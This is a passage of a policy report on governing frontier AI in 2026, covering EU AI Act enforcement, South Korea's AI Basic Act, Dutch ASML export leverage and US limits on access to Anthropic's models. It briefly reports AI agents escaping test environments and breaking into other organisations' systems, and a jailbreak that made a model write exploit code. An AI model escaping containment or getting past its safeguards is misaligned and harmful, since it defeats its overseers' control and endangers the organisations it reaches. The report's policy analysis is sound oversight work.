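The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models most strictly when they pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. The 30,000 chips that would take 39 days to reach California's threshold would reach the European one in about four. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building such a model, but it may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

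Article 55 gives these developers four main duties:

- They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".
- They must protect the model and its infrastructure against attack, for example so that a thief can't copy the model weights.

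The Act leaves much of the detail open. It doesn't require outside testers or set a number of days for reporting an incident. A voluntary Code of Practice adds a staged timetable for incident reports and a list of risks that includes major accidents, help with chemical weapons and loss of control. Signatories must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Norway and Finland asked companies for much the same thing in September.

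Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But the Code binds only those that sign it, and following it doesn't prove that they have complied with the Act. Schwab and colleagues explain that only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

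Near misses are another gap in the reporting rules. If a model finds a way out of its test environment and an engineer closes it in time, the duty to report serious incidents may not apply, because nobody was harmed. Under the Code, the developer decides whether the episode seriously undermines its case that the model is safe enough. If the developer decides it doesn't, the AI Office may never learn of the episode.

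### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict sales of a model or require the developer to withdraw it. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the powers apply no matter where a company has its headquarters, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request. The Commission therefore has a legal right to the kind of access that Britain's institute gets only by consent.

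The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. That equals about 11 days of its sales, and it might accept the fine as a cost of doing business. But if a quarter of its sales came from the Union, an order to withdraw all its models from that market would cost it €5 billion a year in sales, more than eight times the fine.

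The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers when these are not enough. Its AI Office may be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has hired outside help, including METR, which supports its methods for assessing loss of control.

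The first public test of these powers came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three other organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers immediately contested the Act's reach. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market.

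Both readings have some support, and a court may have to decide between them. The Act contains exemptions for research, and a developer can say that it hadn't yet sold the model. But KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out that Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development. The Commission could therefore argue that the companies failed to assess those risks properly, even if the test itself was research.

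OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* raises doubts about how far the Act compels such reports. If OpenAI reported partly to be cooperative, another company might lawfully choose not to report.

The Commission sent each company two requests, asking how many incidents had happened, whether they affected European companies and how the company had changed its risk assessments. It received replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was studying the replies, and it had not fined either company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged European leaders to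 back full enforcement.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It combines support for the AI industry with duties for companies that develop or offer AI, including foreign ones. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, the frontier duties apply only to models that meet all three conditions: training compute above 10²⁶ operations, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk under the European rules but would not be subject to South Korea's frontier duties.

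A company whose model meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks. The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft notice that would require companies to do this throughout the model's life, manage incidents and submit their results. The act itself creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. In South Korea, Schwab and colleagues found a duty to report them only in voluntary guidance for financial companies.

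Other duties depend on how people use a system. According to Cooley (2026), the operator of a "high-impact" system must give a meaningful explanation of its results, protect users, let people intervene and document its safety measures. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both sets of rules. A hospital's diagnostic tool built on a frontier model might be an example.

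It is hard to say which existing models the frontier duties apply to. The American guide doesn't list any, and developers don't always publish their training compute. Korean models are unlikely to qualify, since Schwab and colleagues found no developer in the country with training compute above 10²⁶ operations. The most likely candidates are the newest models from the largest American developers, but the government would also have to find that they meet the other two conditions.

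Foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if they pass 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in total annual revenue, 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in annual revenue from AI services, or an average of one million daily users in South Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported in September 2025 that the rule would cover both companies. A representative gives the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act, a contact in the country.

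South Korea's penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,300. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* says that companies face it only if they ignore a corrective order. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also lists failing to tell users about AI and failing to appoint a representative as grounds for a fine. A company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won takes in 30 million won in about 16 minutes. The minister can order a company to stop an activity, but the maximum fine for disobeying that order is also 30 million won.

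The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally not investigate companies or impose these fines unless there is serious social harm, such as a death or a human-rights violation. According to Slashdot, the ministry may extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions. The fines give foreign developers little reason to comply, though they could still do so to protect their reputations or win government contracts.

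Some American critics think even this light regime goes too far. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls compute thresholds blunt and argues that the government should judge performance instead of demanding so many reports. The argument has some merit, since compute is only a rough guide to danger. But judging performance requires agreed tests and pass marks, which most governments don't have.

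### What the study of twenty jurisdictions found

Schwab and colleagues chose their twenty jurisdictions to cover nine regional groups, preferring places whose languages the team could read. They scored each jurisdiction on its economy, defence, resources and computing, diplomacy, democracy and part in international AI governance, to check that the group covered a wide range. Kenya scored lowest and France highest. Because the sample isn't random, its percentages don't describe middle powers in general.

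In June and July 2026, the researchers searched for laws, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills. They collected 101 documents and coded each provision that dealt with any of four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or checking claims about them, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that too. An AI model, Claude, proposed many of the codes, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

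Of the 382 provisions identified, 85 were legally binding. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, but these include France and Germany, where EU law applies directly. Most binding provisions elsewhere cover someone other than the developer. For instance, all 12 of Britain's come from laws on online safety and on crime and policing.

Only the Union and South Korea had duties in force for developers across the whole economy. The study is less clear about evaluation. Its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the Union imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of the South Korean act as one. Either way, binding duties on developers are a tiny share of the 136 provisions on evaluation, most of which name a kind of test without specifying what result would count as a failure.

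The Union does so well partly because the researchers built their categories from sources that include its AI Act, as they acknowledge. They also studied what the texts require, not whether companies obey. An expert told them that companies in Japan treat a ministry's guidance as an order even when it has no legal force.

### Testing the pooled-market proposal

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to pool their markets and demand tests and audits. According to PYMNTS, they name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the European Union's member states as possible participants. They also propose shared testing facilities and incident monitoring, and a common position before the Geneva summit in June 2027. Schwab and colleagues' data from July 2026 show how much legislation these countries would still need.

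| Possible member | Binding provisions on general-purpose AI | Whom they cover |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | Developers, among others |
| Brazil | 18 | Courts, election campaigns and people covered by criminal law |
| South Korea | 8 | Developers and companies that use their models |
| India | 1 | Online intermediaries |
| Japan | 0 | Nobody by law, though suppliers to the government must meet testing conditions |
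| South Africa | 0 | Nobody; the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 |

Four of the six would need new laws that bind developers. Brazil's legislature has had a general AI bill before it for more than three years. The European Union and South Korea would also have to agree on a threshold, since theirs differ by a factor of ten. Japan's approach might be quicker, because a government can demand test results from its own suppliers without waiting for parliament. It would cover only what the government buys, but ministries and public hospitals are large customers.

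A developer could respond by leaving. Suppose testing and audits for the bloc would cost it €300 million a year, and it makes a profit of €100 million in South Korea and €2 billion in the six markets together. It would leave South Korea if that country alone required them, but it would stay if all six markets did. This is the best argument for pooling. The developer could also sell an older model in the bloc and keep its newest one for customers elsewhere. Companies in Seoul and Munich would then complain that their American competitors had better tools, and each government would be tempted to let the new model in early.

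So far, developers seem to prefer compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Union's Code and answered the Commission's questions. But the Commission hasn't yet asked either company to delay a profitable model.

Even if developers stay, people outside the bloc may gain little. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about this. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers a full risk assessment and others the minimum. Iradukunda replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so following them everywhere would be cheaper than building a separate version for each market. The answer probably depends on what the tests find and how the developer responds. If a test shows that a model helps with cyberattacks, retraining it would also protect a user in Nairobi, but a filter that runs only on European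 accounts would not.

The American government could also retaliate against the rules through trade. President Trump has accused the European Union of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions. A tariff could fall on carmakers or farmers who have nothing to do with AI, and they would press their governments to back down. Acting as a group might help, because the United States would have to confront several trading partners at once, but it might offer one of them a better deal for leaving the group.

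So far, little public evidence shows how well such pressure works against AI rules. The Commission has continued its inquiry, and Bloomberg's report gives no reason for the possible delay to January. In South Korea, CCIA (2025), an American technology industry association, objected to the draft decree's transparency duties and its treatment of high-impact AI. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry kept the decree largely unchanged but paused fines. The association's October comments can't have caused that pause, because the ministry had already announced a grace period in September.

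Independent audits may be easier to defend against charges of discrimination than other conditions of market access. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission audits and publish summaries. A company that already pays for such an audit at home would struggle to call a similar demand from Brazil or Japan discriminatory.

Models that a developer uses only internally are harder to regulate. A company could use its most capable model for years to write code or design its next model without selling it. A ban on sales would not affect that model, even if it was the one most likely to escape. Under the Commission official's interpretation, the Act would apply only after an escape had affected Europe. The EU could instead make the sale of any model conditional on an audit of the whole company, including how it contains models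 it doesn't sell. That would give auditors access to the laboratory, but developers would object that a foreign government was inspecting their research.

### Replies from sceptics and supporters

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that AI safety advocates in middle powers should turn from global governance to national interests. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his case, Europe has repeatedly delayed the AI Act and would find it politically hard to enforce against frontier developers. He also thinks older technology laws reached foreign companies because few people in power were paying attention, whereas more of them now pay attention to AI.

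Leicht's point about delay is weaker than it looks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the Union has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. But according to Lawfare, the delay doesn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, which began on schedule. His point about attention is stronger, since the American president now takes an interest in European technology cases. Schwab and colleagues add that most middle powers already do what he recommends, because their rules mainly cover how people use AI.

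Supporters disagree about how confrontational middle powers should be. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that they must build safety frameworks in close cooperation with Silicon Valley companies. The Korea Times favours starting with voluntary steps and moving to binding rules once the evidence and political will exist. Both approaches would make developers less likely to leave, but governments would have to wait longer before they could refuse a dangerous model.

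Smaller countries could use the Union's powers without joining a formal bloc. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal for governments to keep their own records of serious incidents, using the Code's categories of harm, and share them with the AI Office. If Kenya reported that a model had helped criminals attack its banks, the Commission could question the developer and, if necessary, order changes, which Kenya couldn't do alone. But officials in Brussels would decide whether to act on Kenya's report.

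## The Netherlands and the export of chip-making machines

The Netherlands has some control over the supply of chips that AI developers need, whereas the European Union can threaten developers' sales. Practically every advanced AI chip depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which needs an export licence to send its best machines outside the EU. If the Dutch government tied those licences to safe AI development, it would have leverage over Californian companies of a kind that Britain and Singapore lack. So far it has used licensing mainly to keep the machines from strengthening foreign armed forces, especially China's.

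### How an AI chip depends on ASML

Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, in three steps (van der Lugt, *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, 2024). One machine lays a very thin film on the wafer. A lithography machine then prints a pattern on the film with light, and a third machine etches away the parts the design doesn't need. The factory repeats these steps layer after layer until each chip on the wafer has billions of tiny switches.

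Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. In a common formula, the smallest printable feature is a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The best of them, immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to reach an aperture of 1.35, so their smallest feature is about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and, with the standard aperture of 0.33, can print features as small as about 10 nanometres.

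A factory without EUV can still make some advanced chips by repeating the three steps many more times. This is slow and expensive, and van der Lugt thinks chips can't be mass-produced that way.

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. Several other stages also depend on one to three companies:

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss | Germany |
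| Lasers that power the EUV light source | Trumpf | Germany |
| Checking EUV printing masks for faults | Lasertec | Japan |
| Coating wafers for EUV printing | Tokyo Electron | Japan |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) compares this supply chain with nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a group of states that coordinate their exports of nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A government that wants to keep advanced chips from someone therefore has far fewer companies to watch. The comparison is less helpful on whether a supplier can afford to refuse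 a sale, because the Netherlands would be withholding the main product of Europe's most valuable company, while a country that withholds a nuclear component loses one order.

### Dutch licensing since 2018

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell EUV machines to China. American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts that winter to object, and according to van der Lugt they persuaded the prime minister not to renew the licence when it expired in June 2019. The journal article *Managing dual use technology in an era of great power competition* describes this as revoking the licence. Either way, ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

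The United States then turned to DUV. In March 2021 an American commission on AI and security recommended that Washington, Tokyo and The Hague refuse licences for both kinds of machine as a rule, according to Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*. This was asking for much more, because ASML had sold €5.4 billion worth of DUV machines in 2020 and used the income to develop new ones. The Dutch government resisted until Washington considered applying its foreign direct product rule, which would let it control any foreign machine containing American technology. Van der Lugt writes that American officials also raised their support for Ukraine in the negotiations.

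The Dutch order took effect on 1 September 2023 and required a licence to export the most advanced immersion machines. It named no country but was widely understood to be aimed at China. In January 2024, ASML told investors that it expected no licences that year to ship its NXT:2000 and newer models to China, according to Mint's *US-China tech war*.

The United States had meanwhile gone further, claiming control in October 2023 over slightly older immersion machines, so ASML had to ask the US government for permission to export them. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained the right to decide on ASML's applications by adopting the American restriction and putting two of these models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, on its own list. TRT World's *Netherlands is expanding export restrictions for processor chip machines* reports that the trade minister, Reinette Klever, promised to judge each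 application separately and called the measure a matter of security.

In April 2025 the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to its export controls. That November, the EU added many of the items under Dutch control to its common list, including the most precise immersion machines. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), the updated Dutch order, kept national control of somewhat less precise immersion machines, which align each pattern with the one beneath it to within 1.5 to 2.4 nanometres.

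The latest dispute is about the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chip-making machines in China. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to impose those restrictions itself. In June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to argue that allies should restrict exports only voluntarily (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*). In November his ministry called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

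The US government has mostly chosen what the Netherlands restricts, while the Dutch government has decided when and how strictly. The Dutch government's own stated aims are to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term dependence on others, and to preserve the country's technological lead. In 2024 Klever said that the country's leading position "entails certain responsibilities", which is close to the language of stewardship, but she was talking about military uses of chips. The Netherlands signed both the Norwegian-Finnish call and the Paris Call in 2026, but there is no public sign that it has tied an ASML licence to either.

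### A hypothetical refusal

Suppose an American developer refuses to let outsiders test a new model before release. The Dutch government responds by denying TSMC both new EUV machines and maintenance for its existing ones until the developer allows the testing.

The government would first need legal grounds. It could withdraw a DUV licence fairly easily, because Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) lets it do so for reasons of foreign and security policy, and attach conditions. EUV machines come under the EU's dual-use regulation, which allows similar considerations. The government would have to argue that an untested model could help someone attack a hospital or make a pathogen, and that TSMC's machines contribute to that danger.

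That argument is possible but strained. The government's original reasoning, as quoted by the law firm Kneppelhout, was that advanced chips can help make high-end weapons. A machine in Taiwan is several steps removed from an untested model in California. TSMC makes the chip, a company such as Nvidia designs and sells it, a cloud company installs it, and the developer rents time on it. ASML's lawyers could say that the government was using the licence to put pressure on a developer that isn't ASML's customer.

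Licences can cover specially designed parts and the software and technology needed to use a machine. But TSMC has its own engineers and presumably keeps spare parts, so it could probably keep its machines running without outside servicing for some time.

The refusal would also work slowly. If TSMC had 100 EUV machines and planned to add 20 in the coming year, refusing the new ones would leave its output about 17% below plan, but no lower than today. To reduce current output, the government would also have to stop ASML from servicing existing machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says, without giving a source, that Chinese factories would produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining their DUV machines. EUV machines are more delicate and might fail sooner. Even then, a chip takes months to make, package and install, so the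 developer might not run short for a year or more. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December, so at that pace the model in dispute would be several versions out of date by the time the shortage arrived.

The refusal would hurt ASML first, then TSMC, then everyone who buys TSMC's advanced chips. ASML could sell some of the machines elsewhere, since RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* predicts that it will struggle to meet demand. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in 2024 that top AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips. The share has probably grown since, but a general shortage would still affect far more phones and laptops than AI servers. The government could instead license machines on condition that TSMC made no chips for the developer, but TSMC would then have to track where every chip went after Nvidia sold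 it.

The developer would be the last to suffer. The chips already in its data centres would keep running without permission from ASML or the Dutch government, so the developer could go on using and improving the model that the refusal was meant to stop. The shortage might even help the developer, because smaller rivals with fewer chips, such as Mistral, would find it harder to catch up.

As Belfield points out, chips improve so quickly that a company can't stay at the frontier with a stockpile and has to keep buying new ones, so a long refusal would eventually hurt any developer. But it would do so by slowing the whole industry over several years, which makes it a poor way to get one company to submit one model for testing.

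Belfield also discusses chips with a built-in part that shuts them down unless a digital certificate is regularly renewed. An overseer could use this to switch off computing power that a developer already had. Manufacturers would have to build the part into new chips, so it wouldn't help with those already installed. Whoever issued the certificates would also gain great coercive power, and the American government would be very unlikely to let the Dutch government issue them alone.

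### American and Chinese leverage

The United States could retaliate faster than the Netherlands could create a shortage. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. Washington couldn't order ASML to ship a machine to Taiwan, but it could stop ASML from building machines for anyone by withholding the American parts. The United States is also the Netherlands' most important security partner, so a Dutch minister trying to delay a Californian AI model would have to be ready for questions about tariffs, NATO and Ukraine.

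A refusal aimed at a Chinese developer would be legally easier, because Chinese factories already need Dutch licences for many machines, but it would be expensive. China accounted for about a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing there could cut revenue by 14–15%, IO+ reports. He also expects tighter limits to make Chinese companies build their own machines sooner. In June the Austrian magazine trend reported in *ASML weist US-Bedenken über Chip-Anlage für China zurück* that Chinese scientists were said to have built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype is a long way from a reliable product, but every refusal gives China another reason to turn it into one.

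The Nexperia dispute of 2025 showed how quickly China could retaliate. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use by the billion. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block the company's decisions, because it feared that Nexperia's management was moving technology and production out of Europe. Within days China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of the chips the company makes in Europe. Carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. China began allowing some exports again in November, after talks with the United States, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

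Intervening in a Chinese-owned company, as the Netherlands did with Nexperia, is more provocative than refusing a licence, and Nexperia's chips were unusually easy for China to hold back because so many passed through Chinese factories. But carmakers felt the shortage within the seven weeks that the Dutch order lasted, while a refusal of EUV machines would barely have begun to affect developers in that time.

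### The need for other suppliers

No rival could replace ASML's EUV machines, so in principle the Netherlands could refuse to export them alone. It would still need partners, since TSMC and Samsung would bear much of the cost and their governments would object. Germany would have a say too, because ASML depends on Zeiss's mirrors. UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China* reports that people in Germany have already voiced concern about the MATCH Act.

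Acting together would make retaliation harder, as a pooled market would. The United States couldn't punish Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the Netherlands all at once without damaging the supply of chips to its own companies. But this group would be easy to split, because Taiwan depends on American weapons, and Japan and South Korea host American troops.

### Whether a threat could work

The best reply to these objections is that the suppliers might never have to carry out the threat. American companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and those plans assume a steady supply of new chips. Even a small chance of losing that supply in two years could make an outside test seem a minor burden. A refusal would take effect slowly, but that matters less because investors care about what will happen in two years.

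The history of Dutch licensing supports this reply. The Netherlands first agreed to restrict DUV machines when the United States was still only considering the foreign direct product rule, so the threat alone was enough. But the Dutch government believed this threat because the United States could carry it out with little harm to itself. A Dutch threat against American developers would be less believable, since ASML would lose sales at once and the developers would hardly be affected for a year.

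Belfield proposes a more believable version called the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would sell large quantities of top AI chips only to countries that an international agency had found to be following agreed safety rules. Similarly, members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear material only under international safeguards. Belfield thinks suppliers would join to protect themselves from unsafe models built in other countries and to keep countries with lax rules from undercutting their companies. Because the rules would be general and known in advance, no government would have to confront one particular company.

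This could work against a country that tried to attract developers by promising not to supervise them. It is much less useful against the United States, which Belfield counts among the suppliers whose cooperation the agreement needs. If the US government didn't want its developers tested, it could weaken the rules or refuse to join.

The Netherlands could do better by bargaining with the American government, which needs Dutch help to keep advanced machines out of China unless it is willing to force an ally. The Hague could offer tighter rules on servicing the machines in return for access to the results of the US government's tests of frontier models. That would be a modest gain, but it wouldn't require anyone to stop making chips. The MATCH Act would remove most of this bargaining power, because Washington would impose the restrictions whether or not the Netherlands agreed.

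## Restricted access to Claude Mythos and Claude Fable in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model from the public and itself chose who could use it. In June the US government took about a day to cut the rest of the world off from Anthropic's two newest models, whereas a Dutch refusal to export chip-making machines might take a year or more to affect an AI developer. Middle powers had little influence over either Anthropic's decision or the US government's, although their banks and governments wanted the models to find weaknesses in their own software.

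### Who got Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it did not plan to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Such a model could help a criminal break into a bank, or help the bank find and repair the flaw first, so Anthropic gave it to defenders. It named 11 outside partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also received the model for testing.

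Anthropic made this first selection itself. A commentary in UN Today objected that a private company was deciding who could use a strategic technology, without a government mandate or international oversight. But by the end of April, the White House had rejected a plan to add about 70 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The company replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

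European governments spent weeks asking for access to Mythos. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded it after learning that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks use every day. At the end of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join the programme, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to settle the terms, and *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* reports that one open question was how much access the company would gain to the EU's systems while ENISA used the model.

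On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes them as mostly providers of critical infrastructure but names no organisation or country. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and credits the list to an Anthropic blog. The evidence is best for Japan. *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* reported that the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the government and several financial institutions were among the new users. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* reported that the government did not disclose whether any company outside finance had access.

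### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

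Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company agreed that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but only through a fair process set out in law.

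The concern was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger, reporting that every other model the company tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. The company also says that researchers at the US Commerce Department tested the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

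Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence when an export might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had often sent private letters of this kind about chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

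Both grounds depend on treating the use of a model as an export. A user in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model weights stay on the company's servers. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department control such use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a likely defence based on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. It finds this defence weak because, under existing rules, the mere possibility of extracting a technology does not count as releasing it. A rule about Russian and Chinese military intelligence also seems a poor justification for shutting out ordinary users in Norway.

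On 18 June, members of Congress raised questions about the order in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he let more than 100 American institutions and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A Canadian engineer at an approved American bank could now use the model, but not one at a bank in Toronto. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day after an 18-day absence, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

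Anthropic made promises to the US government in return. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic also said it would give "designated government partners" in the United States earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It made no similar promise to any other government. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

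### What foreign users lost

For most people the loss was small. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, American customers lost it too, and Anthropic's older public models kept working. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that some organisations could also keep using Mythos Preview.

Defenders of foreign networks lost more. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies whose cyber capabilities "were stunted by the loss". Within days, ENISA lost the access it had been offered, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reported that ENISA had received Mythos 5 by 10 September. That was more than three months after the first offer, and Anthropic had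 already launched Mythos 5.1.

In September, Anthropic did not give the British institute, AISI, access to Mythos 5.1 before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had left AISI out of such testing. The decision may not have been Anthropic's alone. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had tested them. OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the request may not have ruled out early testing altogether. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) said the White House was reportedly reversing its decision.

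| Foreign body | What it received | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Britain | Mythos Preview and Fable 5, for testing before launch | Did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch, reportedly after a White House request |
| ENISA, European Union | An offer of Mythos at the end of May | Lost it through the order of 12 June; had Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| Japanese government, several Japanese financial institutions and others in more than 15 countries | Mythos Preview, under the expansion of 2 June | Had to wait for Mythos 5 while American institutions got it back first |

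### Depending on a model while overseeing it

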